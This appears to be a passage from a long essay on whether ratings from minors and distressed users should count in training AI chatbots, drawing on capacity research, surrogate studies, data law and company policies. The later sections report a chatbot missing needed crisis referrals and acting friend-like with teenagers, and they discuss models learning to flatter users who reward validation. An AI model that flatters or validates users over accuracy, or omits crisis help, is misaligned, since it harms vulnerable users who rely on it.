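Rating an AI's replies can involve either kind of judgement. A 14-year-old who compares two explanations of fractions is under no pressure and can reason about them nearly as well as an adult. The same 14-year-old might rate a reply about friends who went out without them while still angry and hurt. Choosing between comfort now and friendship later resembles choosing between a small sum today and a larger one later, which young people find harder. An assistant that talks like a friend might also have some of a friend's influence, although these studies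 did not test that.

A developer can therefore learn more from the topic of a conversation and the timing of the rating than from the user's age. Steinberg pointed out that teenagers in heated situations usually have no time to consult an adult. A developer can give them that time by asking for the rating the next day. The delay could help a 14-year-old who reasons well once calm, but it won't help an 8-year-old who did not understand the reply.

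Teenagers may want something that worries adults even when they are calm. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 11- to 15-year-olds read about somebody else's problem, and more of them preferred the chatbot that said it cared. Momentary distress does not explain that preference very well, so a developer who wants to discount it needs another reason.

### Depression and psychosis

Distress does not reliably take away the ability to decide, even when it amounts to a serious illness. In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, published in 1995, Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum tested understanding, reasoning and appreciation in 92 people hospitalized with major depression. According to *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, 70 of them had no impairment in any of the three. The other 22 had an impairment in at least one, and half of those 22 had trouble with appreciation.

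Sullivan and Youngner (1994) explain that appreciation deserves separate attention because depression can weaken a patient's sense that the medical facts matter to them while leaving their grasp of those facts intact. They conclude that a diagnosis of major depression is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a patient's decision-making is impaired.

This makes it harder to check whether distressed users understood a reply. A user might correctly report that reply B suggested asking one of the friends what happened, yet feel certain that no friend of theirs could have an innocent explanation. That user would get full marks on a factual quiz, so to detect the problem a developer would also have to ask whether the user thought the suggestion could apply to them, and why.

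Ganzini, Lee and colleagues, in *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, also studied whether depressed patients change their minds when they recover. They interviewed 43 elderly people with major depression when they entered a psychiatric ward and again when they left, asking which treatments they would want to keep them alive in their current health and in two imagined illnesses. According to MDedge, a news service for doctors, most patients did not want more treatment after their depression lifted, but the most severely depressed did.

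*The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy* (Lee and Ganzini, 1994) studied older veterans in hospital for physical illnesses and found that those with mild or moderate depression had the same wishes after treatment for depression as before. MDedge reports a study by Garrett and colleagues of more than 2,500 people over 65 with chronic conditions, in which the depressed patients wanted more treatment than the others. A doctor who corrected for depression by assuming that it makes people refuse care would often have corrected in the wrong direction.

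These patients were elderly and may already have had settled views about ventilators. A user's preference for a comforting reply on a bad night is probably less stable. Still, the studies suggest that severe depression is a better reason to doubt a person's preferences than depression alone, and that developers should check which way distress shifts ratings before they adjust for it.

Acute psychosis impairs capacity more often. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* cites a study in which 67% of patients with schizophrenia and 69% of those with bipolar disorder lacked capacity on admission to a psychiatric hospital. But diagnosis alone doesn't show that a patient lacks capacity. In another study in the same review, 29 of 131 patients treated against their will during a psychotic episode scored above three quarters of the maximum on all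 four abilities.

Capacity also differs between stages of an illness. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* compared people with schizophrenia and people without a psychiatric disorder on the MacArthur tests. Hospital patients typically scored 1.17 standard deviations below the comparison group, and stable outpatients 0.53 below. At those gaps, a random person from the comparison group would outscore a random hospital patient about 80% of the time and a random stable outpatient about 65% of the time, so many stable outpatients would do better than people with no diagnosis.

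A user who writes "I've been depressed for months" gives a developer weak evidence that their ratings are unreliable. The evidence is stronger when a user writes that the neighbours are sending messages through the television, at least for ratings of replies on that subject. In Sharma and colleagues' records, Claude users who had accepted a false belief rarely regretted it, which also suggests that ratings from such users are unreliable.

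### Calm people misjudge distress

The economist George Loewenstein coined the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for two errors. People in a calm, or cold, state underestimate how much hunger, pain, fear or craving will change what they want. People already in such a hot state underestimate how much it is affecting them, so they expect to keep wanting what they want now.

*Hot-cold empathy gap* describes an experiment by Loewenstein, Sayette and others in which smokers predicted how much they would value a cigarette in a later session, when they would be craving one. Those who weren't craving a cigarette when they made the prediction guessed too low, while those who were already craving one did not. The first group had felt cravings many times before, but remembering them wasn't enough to correct the guess.

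The same errors affect judgements about other people. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) propose in *Changing Places* that we judge someone else's emotional reaction in two steps. We first imagine how we would react, then adjust for how the other person differs from us. If a calm person gets the first step wrong, they adjust from a wrong estimate. Loewenstein suggested that this may be why doctors and nurses give patients too little pain relief.

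The gap gives a developer reason to distrust both the distressed user and the calm panel that might replace them. In the earlier invented example of an anxiety attack, the validating reply brought 8 units of relief and 3 of later harm, for a total of 5. This was slightly better than the candid reply, which brought 3 units of relief and 1 of later benefit, for a total of 4. A calm panel could correctly ask what this person would choose if they were thinking clearly, but imagine only half the relief from each reply. It would then score the validating reply at 1 and the candid one at 2.5, and wrongly choose the candid reply.

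The user can make the opposite error. Someone who feels that the night will never end may ignore what happens afterwards and compare only 8 with 3. They would choose the validating reply even if its later harm were 10, making its true total −2.

The distressed user is better placed to judge how much the reply helped at the time, while the calm observer can better see later effects that the user is ignoring. A developer would learn more by asking the user about relief and measuring the later effects separately than by letting either one judge the reply overall. Asking the user to rate the reply the next day does not avoid the problem, because by then the user is calm and has to guess how they felt while distressed, even if they remember the conversation.

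### How well relatives predict patients' wishes

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a husband, wife or adult child. Surrogates know the patient far better than a reviewer knows a chatbot user. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues that pooled 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

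More than nine in ten of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to keep the patient alive, so relatives were unlikely to guess carelessly. But researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they compare surrogates' guesses with what healthy or recovering people expect to want. If the empathy gap distorts those expectations, surrogates could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the actual patient's wishes.

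Newer findings are largely similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies of surrogates who imagined that the patient had lost mental capacity. The agreement rates it lists ranged from 33% to 100%, and half were 71% or lower.

High agreement can also mislead, because it may only mean that nearly everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke and found 76.5% agreement overall. The table's third column shows how often a stranger who always guessed the more common answer would have been right. The last column gives the number of patients who chose the less common answer and how many of them the surrogates identified.

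| Decision | Surrogates right | Always guessing the commoner answer | Unusual wishes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Joining a standard clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

The stranger does better every time. Statisticians correct for chance agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the first decision, patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so their answers would match by chance in 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of cases. They actually matched in 96%, so kappa is (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. For a fourth decision, about a newer kind of trial, kappa was −0.02.

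Surrogates therefore added very little to what anyone could have guessed, and they mostly missed the patients who differed from the majority. A panel could easily make the same mistake with the pupil who can't face school. If most such pupils are behind with homework, a panel that recommends study tips will usually be right but will fail those who are being bullied.

The evidence conflicts on whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. In one of the dementia studies, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate, and in another, listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher helped. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which earlier discussions made surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know" but no more accurate. If that is right, talking can make surrogates overconfident.

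In interviews for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates said that decisions should follow their partner's wishes, but they could not entirely put their own wishes aside. The study suggests that some of their errors come from being more or less willing to take risks than their partner, not only from a lack of information.

Professionals also make decisions that differ from what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. Some of that mismatch probably reflects poor record-keeping and conversations that never took place, so the figure does not measure doctors' judgement alone. It does show that a well-meaning institution can act very differently from what the people it serves want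 when nobody checks its decisions against their preferences.

### Whose values should count for children's health?

Health economists have a version of the developer's problem, because they need a single set of values for all children rather than the wishes of one patient. The EQ-5D-Y questionnaire describes a child's health in five respects: walking, self-care, usual activities, pain, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. To decide which treatments to fund, a health service needs someone to put a number on how bad each combination of problems is.

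Under the international protocol for the three-level version of the questionnaire, adults from the general public imagine a 10-year-old in each state of health. *Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States* explains that the protocol uses adults because they vote and pay for the health service, and because children have little experience of making medical decisions.

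Whether a health service uses adults' or adolescents' values can change which treatment it funds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adults value relieving a child's pain at 0.30 and relieving sadness at 0.20, while adolescents value them at 0.20 and 0.25. A service with money for only one of two equally expensive treatments would fund the painkiller if it used the adults' values, and the treatment for sadness if it used the adolescents'.

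Adults also give different answers depending on whom they imagine. Kind, Klose and colleagues (2015), in *Can adult weights be used to value child health states?*, asked adults in Germany, Spain and England to score the same health states for themselves and then for either another adult or a 10-year-old. Later research has confirmed that adults give different values when they imagine a child than when they imagine themselves, so a health service cannot simply reuse its adult values for children.

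*Understanding Canadian stakeholders’ views on measuring and valuing health for children* reports that adolescents' preferences also differ from adults', which has led some researchers to call for a separate set of values. In *Proceedings of Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) Conference Birmingham 2018* (2018), David Mott and colleagues pointed out that asking either group is difficult, because standard valuation tasks are demanding even for adults, and adults may find it hard to answer as a child would. They suggested asking adolescents directly, using simpler choices between pairs of health states.

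The case for adult valuers is weaker with chatbots. Taxpayers have a claim to say how public money is spent, but a company that trains a model is not spending their money. The argument that adults have more experience applies better, because they know more about how friendships and illnesses turn out, but few of today's adults had an AI assistant when they were 13.

Comparing two imagined states of health is a calm task, and people do tasks of this kind about as well at 16 as they ever will. If adolescents care more than adults do about a particular problem, that alone does not show that they are mistaken.

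### People who restrict other people's choices

A panel of adults might at least try to set its own tastes aside. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels tested how well people do this when they have nothing to gain in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2020). They let 303 participants in Cologne decide which options a later participant could have. Each option combined a payment on the day with another six months later, and options that paid more early paid less in total. The table shows one of the menus and how often participants withheld each option.

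| Option | Paid today | Paid in six months | Withheld by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 6.0% |
| Middle | €3 | €10 | 9.3% |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 | 32.0% |

Participants often removed an option from another person's menu even though they could have sent a message or marked the option as a bad idea. In 65% of the cases where they restricted a menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the other person. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." But 38% of participants never removed anything from the main menus, so a developer who recruited a panel would also be choosing how willing its members were to intervene.

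Economists often justify such restrictions by saying that people are tempted by immediate money. To test whether participants restricted menus for this reason, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment on some menus by a week, so that none offered immediate cash. Participants restricted those menus slightly more, if anything. They disapproved of impatience whether or not temptation had caused it. A panel might likewise mark down a comforting reply because its members think people should be tougher, and sincerely describe this as protecting users from a bias.

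The researchers had measured participants' own patience several days earlier. Among those who imposed restrictions, the most patient capped others' same-day payment about €1 lower than the least patient did, on menus where the largest same-day payment was €4 to €6. They were holding others to their own ideals. If they had been trying to save others from a weakness they saw in themselves, the impatient ones would have been stricter.

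Participants also misjudged what others wanted. The least patient participants expected people to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient ones expected. As a result, among those who restricted others, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient.

Participants were stricter with someone who said "I am an impatient person" and often regretted it than with someone who was happy to be impatient. In a follow-up on choices under uncertainty, *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), participants who learned what the other person preferred still relied on their own preference about as much as on the other person's when they imposed an option. They also tended to impose the risk-free option, which they would not always have chosen for themselves.

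Decisions about small sums in a laboratory are very different from those involving a user in crisis, and these participants lacked clinicians' training. But the pattern extended to their political opinions. Participants who drank less were more supportive of raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country, where they would not have to pay them.

### When a substitute would do better

Replacing someone's judgement helps only if the substitute makes fewer errors. The medical studies allow a rough comparison. If relatives had decided for all 92 depressed patients in the MacArthur study, with the accuracy that Shalowitz and colleagues found, they would have got about 29 decisions wrong. If the patients had decided for themselves, and all 22 with an impairment had chosen wrongly, there would have been 22 errors.

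If relatives had decided only for those 22 patients, they would have made about 7 errors. That would have reduced the number of errors if more than 7 of the 22 had otherwise made a choice they would reject when well. Two thirds of the schizophrenia patients lacked capacity at admission. In a group like that, replacing everyone's decision would leave the number of errors unchanged if those without capacity chose wrongly about half the time.

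The comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, assumes that unimpaired patients make none, and uses an accuracy rate from decisions about life support. It still suggests that a diagnosis of depression is a poor reason to hand a decision to someone else, while a demonstrated impairment may be a good one. For minors, the same reasoning favours keeping a 14-year-old's rating of a matter they can consider calmly, since the adults who would rate it instead have shown no comparable skill at guessing what 14-year-olds want.

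A panel that judges replies for training has an easier job than a relative in one respect, because it needs to be right about a group rather than about each person. But the Cologne experiment suggests that panel members would err towards their own ideals, and those errors cancel out only if the ideals differ. Twenty psychologists with the same training and similar views about self-reliance could agree almost perfectly and be wrong in the same direction.

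People rarely check judgement that they agree with. Harris (2017), in *Teen Health Care Decisions*, observes that doctors routinely accept consent from patients whose competence is doubtful, but tend to question capacity when a patient refuses what they recommend. If a developer looked for impairment only in ratings that its clinicians disliked, it would find some, because about a quarter of depressed inpatients have impaired judgement. But it would not learn how many of the ratings its clinicians liked came from people who were just as impaired.

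## Who decides under present law and company policy

Several branches of law offer models for deciding on another person's behalf, but the rules that govern training data mostly concern consent and privacy. They determine whether a company may use a child's conversation, while the company decides how much the child's approval of an answer should count in training. If a doctor questions a patient's capacity only because the patient refused treatment, the patient can take the dispute to a court. Users would rarely find out that a developer had discounted their ratings, and they have no similar way to challenge the decision.

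### Legal models for deciding on someone's behalf

English law lets some children consent to medical treatment without their parents. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two against Victoria Gillick, a mother with daughters under 16 who had challenged government guidance that let doctors prescribe contraception to girls of that age without telling their parents. Lord Scarman held that parents lose the right to decide a matter once their child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up their own mind about it. Doctors judge this separately for each decision, so a 14-year-old may be able to consent to a vaccination but not to heart surgery.

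A competent child's refusal carries less weight than consent. In the early 1990s the Court of Appeal held that judges can order treatment that such a child has refused. This asymmetry makes some sense in medicine, because a child who consents is agreeing to something a doctor has already recommended. It would be a bad model for ratings, because no professional has checked the reply a teenager approves of, and the records of Claude conversations suggest that a thumbs down after regretted advice is better evidence than a thumbs up after flattery.

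Children under 16 have to show that they are competent, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people aged 16 and over in England and Wales can decide for themselves. Anyone who disputes this must show that the person cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or communicate a decision, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Neither a diagnosis nor an unwise choice proves this. If a person lacks capacity for a decision, whoever acts for them must pursue their best interests, taking account of their wishes, their values and the views of people close to them.

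Distress can briefly remove a person's capacity to make decisions. In a 1997 case, before the Act, a woman known as MB agreed to a caesarean but panicked whenever doctors tried to give her the anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal held that fear had left her temporarily unable to decide, and it allowed the operation. It also warned that fear can be a rational reason to refuse, so judges must consider how the fear has affected the person's ability to choose. Bernheim and Rangel treat distress similarly.

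The Act also requires anyone deciding for another person to consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity, and when. MB's doctors could not wait for her to calm down, but a developer can nearly always wait for a distressed user to do so, because no part of training a model has to happen during the crisis.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child lets children be heard but does not let them decide. A child who can form views has a right to express them on all matters that affect the child, and adults must give those views "due weight" according to the child's age and maturity. In 2009, the UN committee that monitors the convention discouraged minimum ages for this right and asked decision-makers to tell children how their views were considered. In 2021, it said countries should ensure that digital companies consult children when developing products. The convention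 binds governments, not companies, and the United States has never ratified it.

The committee uses "due weight" with a judge or social worker in mind, someone who listens to a child, takes the child's reasons seriously and explains the outcome. A 13-year-old who presses a rating button and hears nothing more has not had that kind of hearing, whether the developer counts the rating in full or multiplies it by a half.

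The later UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, also in Article 12, requires governments to help disabled people exercise their legal capacity. In 2014 its monitoring committee went further and called for an end to substitute decision-making. Where nobody can establish what a person wants, the committee said others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than an outsider's view of their interests. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues objected in 2015 that this could deny people in severe psychosis the treatment they need. Even so, support is a sensible first step for a developer, who could explain the replies more clearly or offer a third one before discounting anybody's choice. Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest, and a developer that alone judges its own users' ratings would struggle to meet that requirement.

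A psychiatric advance directive lets someone who is well record which treatments they want or refuse in a later crisis. Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in Britain and reported in 2021 that 82% of 565 respondents favoured directives that would bind them even if they objected when ill. Most of those in favour said illness distorted their thinking. Such people have been through a crisis before, so their advance choices are less exposed to the hot-cold empathy gap than a first-time user's would be. A 12-year-old who has never had a crisis can't give a developer an instruction of the same quality.

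The legal force of these directives varies. In England, doctors can override an advance refusal of psychiatric medication if the patient is detained under the Mental Health Act. In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), an American appeals court struck down a state law that made directives easier to override for committed psychiatric patients than for everyone else.

| Model | Who decides | Who hears a dispute |
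|---|---|---|
| Gillick competence | The child, if a professional finds the child competent; otherwise usually a parent | The High Court |
| Mental Capacity Act | The person; if they lack capacity, whoever is acting for them | The Court of Protection |
| Children's convention | Usually an adult, after hearing the child | National courts, then a UN committee in some countries |
| Disability convention | The person, with support | An independent authority or court |
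| Advance directive | The person, beforehand | The courts |
| A rating used in training | The developer | A privacy regulator, if the data were unlawfully used |

### Rules on training with children's data

The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to companies that know a user is that young. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. The amended rule requires separate consent before a company discloses a child's data to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC has said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. The rule also bars companies from keeping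 the data indefinitely. A company that trains its own model on a child's chats can still rely on the parent's general consent if it has told the parent about that use.

The FTC can require companies to destroy models as well as data. Under a 2022 settlement over the children's weight-loss programme Kurbo, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy specified data and any models or algorithms built with personal information that Kurbo had collected from children under 13 (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). A 2021 order against the photo app Everalbum imposed a similar duty for biometric data.

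In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle FTC allegations that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely and kept transcripts after parents asked it to delete them. According to the complaint, the recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. If the complaint was right, the recordings were good evidence about children, but Amazon had no right to keep them. A company may also have a parent's valid consent to use a nine-year-old's ratings even though those ratings are poor evidence of what is good for a nine-year-old.

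COPPA stops protecting children when they turn 13, which is also ChatGPT's minimum age. Some states fill part of the gap. Under New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, a company that knows a user is aged 13 to 17 may process the user's data only if strictly necessary for certain purposes, or with the teenager's own informed consent. The permitted internal purposes do not include research and development, so training a future model on a 15-year-old's chats would seem to require the 15-year-old's consent. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

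California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, regulates the product, not its training data. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users and remind known minors to take breaks. A second California bill came closer to the problem of misleading approval. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors' use. That bill too concerned how a chatbot behaves, so a developer could have complied while giving every child's thumbs up full weight in training.

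In the European Union, children can consent to an online service's use of their personal data at 16, or at a lower age if their country sets one, down to 13. Britain set the age at 13. But companies can also train models on personal data without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interests", if people's interests do not outweigh the company's. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, companies must take particular care when weighing those interests if the person is a child. European regulators can also intervene after a model is trained. The European Data Protection Board, as Jones notes, has named deleting a model as a possible remedy for unlawful use of personal data.

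Two European rules concern harm rather than permission. The EU's AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Under the British data regulator's Children's Code, online services that under-18s are likely to access should not use children's data in ways shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing. Of all these laws, this provision comes closest to addressing what a child's rating proves. It could apply even where everyone had consented, if researchers showed that training on teenagers' approval made a chatbot worse for teenagers, but nobody has yet collected that evidence.

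### What the companies do

OpenAI trains on the conversations of individual ChatGPT users unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Pressing the button therefore records an opinion and also gives permission to use everything said earlier in the conversation. A distressed user who presses it to say thank you may not know about the permission. OpenAI mentions no exception for teenagers, so a 14-year-old whose parent had switched training off could apparently still release a conversation for training with one click.

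Parents can control that switch only if the teenager has agreed to link accounts; otherwise, the teenager decides. For linked accounts, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the setting "Improve the model for everyone" as on by default, so the teenager's conversations are available for training if the parent changes nothing. Both arrangements concern permission. OpenAI's help pages on training, age prediction and teenagers do not state whether OpenAI gives any weight to ratings from under-18 accounts, or how much.

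Other companies have different policies. When Google prepared to open Gemini to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts in 2025, it said it would not train on their data. Meta said the same year that it would train on European adults' public posts and on people's exchanges with its assistant, but not on the public posts of under-18s. That exclusion did not expressly cover what teenagers type to the assistant. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, and since 2025 it has let consumer users choose whether it may train on their chats. It closes accounts that it finds belong to minors, but this does not undo any training already done on ratings from those accounts.

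These commitments concern whether a minor's data enters training at all. A company that excludes all children's data avoids the privacy problem but loses feedback from bullied pupils who know which reply they needed.

Any rule about minors depends on knowing which users are minors. ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use it and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An account that appears to belong to someone under 18 moves into teen mode even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth. An adult put in teen mode by mistake can show a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days.

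OpenAI concedes that the system makes mistakes. This appeal mainly corrects those that classify adults as minors, because a 14-year-old who is given the adult version usually has no reason to complain.

Suppose an assistant has 9,000 adult users and 1,000 teenagers, of whom 300 registered as adults. Age prediction finds half of those 300 and wrongly flags 2% of the adults. Half of the flagged adults prove their age, and the rest don't bother or don't want to hand over a document. Teen mode then holds 850 teenagers and 90 adults, while 150 teenagers remain among the adults. A developer who excluded all ratings from teen mode would lose those 90 adults' ratings and still count the 150 teenagers as adults. The 850 teenagers would not necessarily represent the 150, because teenagers who lie about their age may well differ from those who don't.

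OpenAI also replaces teenagers' judgement directly, through a written standard. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles in it for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should prioritise teenagers' safety, steer them towards help offline and treat them as teenagers. OpenAI also promises to be open about how its systems are meant to act. Under the current Model Spec, as quoted in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the model should not suggest that it has feelings for a user under 18 or claim consciousness.

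This is a proxy in the sense used here, because OpenAI and the experts it consulted decided in advance what kind of warmth is good for a teenager. That decision conflicts with the preference for a caring chatbot that Kim and colleagues found among adolescents. If OpenAI trains on both teenagers' ratings and the written standard, the two signals will sometimes reward opposite replies. The published documents don't explain how the company resolves such conflicts.

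### ChatGPT for Teens

Some critics want to keep minors off chatbots altogether, which would also settle whether their ratings should count in training. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026), OpenAI replied that this would be like asking an earlier generation to avoid search engines until 18. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

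OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), it automatically applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It steers homework questions towards a study mode with hints and guiding questions, reminds users to take breaks, and limits sensitive content. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, now including eating disorders, but they can't read the conversations (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

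The new teen mode uses the same underlying ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. If so, teenagers' ratings that enter training can affect the replies adults receive, and vice versa, with the teen protections applied on top of the shared model.

The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families. Its first response, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, called a distinct experience for minors the right direction and asked for evidence that it worked. After the launch, the institute looked for that evidence by repeating a set of prompts it had run on ChatGPT in July and early August. It used the same kinds of accounts both times and more than 4,000 prompts in all.

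On 7 October it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The model refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised. But it failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought were needed, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode over many days of testing, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

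OpenAI disputed the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes the company's reply that most of the testing may have begun and ended before parental controls had finished activating. That could explain the missing alerts. The institute took the pattern to mean that alerts depend on an account's history, but the controls on older accounts would also have had more time to activate, so the pattern fits either explanation.

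The reply explains the other failures much less well. A delay in starting a parental control should not cause the model to omit a crisis helpline, or prevent age prediction from flagging a user who says they are 13. The institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in teen mode before repeating the prompts. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the new mode caused any change, since OpenAI may have altered other things in those weeks. But the rate of missed referrals after the launch is worrying whatever the cause. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it reviews, so hostility is an unlikely motive for its harsh verdict.

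For ratings, the failure of age prediction matters most. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that two thirds of Americans aged 9 to 17 have used AI chatbots and that 40% of everyone in that age group mention ChatGPT. Some of these users are presumably under 13. If they register as adults and the system doesn't detect it, their approval enters training as adult approval, and neither COPPA nor any rule for discounting minors' ratings will prevent this.

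The test covered only ChatGPT's replies, which an outside group can see by posing as a teenager. The institute would need access to OpenAI's training records to check what happens to a teenager's thumbs-up ratings.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs a platform where people talk to invented characters, including some that pose as therapists. Jones reports that the company confirms in its training disclosure that it trains its models on users' interactions. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that a chatbot had exploited him and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled in October 2026. Nobody outside the company knows whether the boy's chats were used to train its models.

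Character.ai stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to the states' objection, the company's assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). A company called Smirks and Pangs made the first bid for the platform, offering $10 million on the condition that a court order allow the chats to be moved without users' further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

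More than 40 attorneys general intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy, arguing that the buyer would have no duty to honour users' requests to delete their data. In the filing described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they also pointed out that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them. In November they asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale.

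They got part of what they wanted. On 2 December, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The AI models will move to the new owner, as will adults' accounts and chats so that people can keep using them, but under-18 accounts and their data will not. The sale still needs the court's approval, and hearings are set for 7 and 8 December.

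The terms protect minors' privacy but do not remove their influence on the models. If a 15-year-old's devotion to a flattering character made a model more likely to give flattering replies, deleting the chats will not reverse that effect. Teenagers who registered as adults presumably count as adults under the terms, so their chats will move with those of actual adults.

Separating out the minors' influence may be feasible. According to the states' filings, which Jones cites, the company told its proposed buyer that it had recorded the source of each model's training data and the consents that applied. With those records, a court could at least identify which models were trained on minors' data. Jones wants the sale paused until the records are checked, and cites Kurbo as a precedent for destroying models built on unlawfully collected data. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that Character.AI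 lacked parental consent for children under 13 and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. If a court agreed, the Kurbo remedy would fit, but it would not extend to a 15-year-old who had clicked through valid terms, even though that user's approval might have distorted the model more.

### Weighing the candidates

Users know better than anyone how much a reply helped at the time, and they have the strongest claim to decide whether a company may keep and use their conversations. They have a weaker claim to decide how their ratings change the model, because those changes mainly affect other people. OpenAI's feedback button currently combines rating a reply with sharing the conversation. Users ought to be able to report a bad reply without sharing the conversation, and sharing it should not count as endorsing the reply.

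Under most of these laws, parents decide for children under 13. This works tolerably for giving permission but badly for judging ratings, because a parent who can't read the conversation can't tell whether the child gave a heart to a clear explanation of fractions or to a promise to be friends forever. Letting parents read everything would solve that but create a worse problem, since children would stop confiding whatever they didn't want their parents to know, and some of the most important conversations are about the parents. Gillick's opponents made the same argument about contraception, and the majority of the judges accepted it.

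Clinicians can predict the effects of a reply better than parents or developers can. They are less reliable at weighing comfort against candour, where they may impose their own values, as other stand-ins do. A developer would do best to ask clinicians factual questions, such as whether a reply is likely to make panic attacks more frequent, and to ask people who have had panic attacks for the value judgements.

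The developer decides now, and some of the work has to stay with it because only the developer can train one model with a group's ratings and another without them, then compare the results. But its own interests can bias what it does with those results. Character.AI's bankruptcy points to another problem. A company can change its policy whenever it wants, and a bankruptcy can transfer that power to the highest bidder.

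Regulators can outlast a company's owner and force the company to open its records. In the Kurbo and Everalbum cases, they also showed that they can order a company to delete a finished model. But they act late, usually after a complaint, and the laws they enforce cover consent but very little about evidence. Letting a government agency choose whose approval counts would also be dangerous, because an agency that could discount distressed users might later discount angry or unpatriotic ones. It would be safer to let a regulator require that a company publish its rule for discounting ratings and allow outsiders to test whether the rule does what the company claims. The company would still write the rule.

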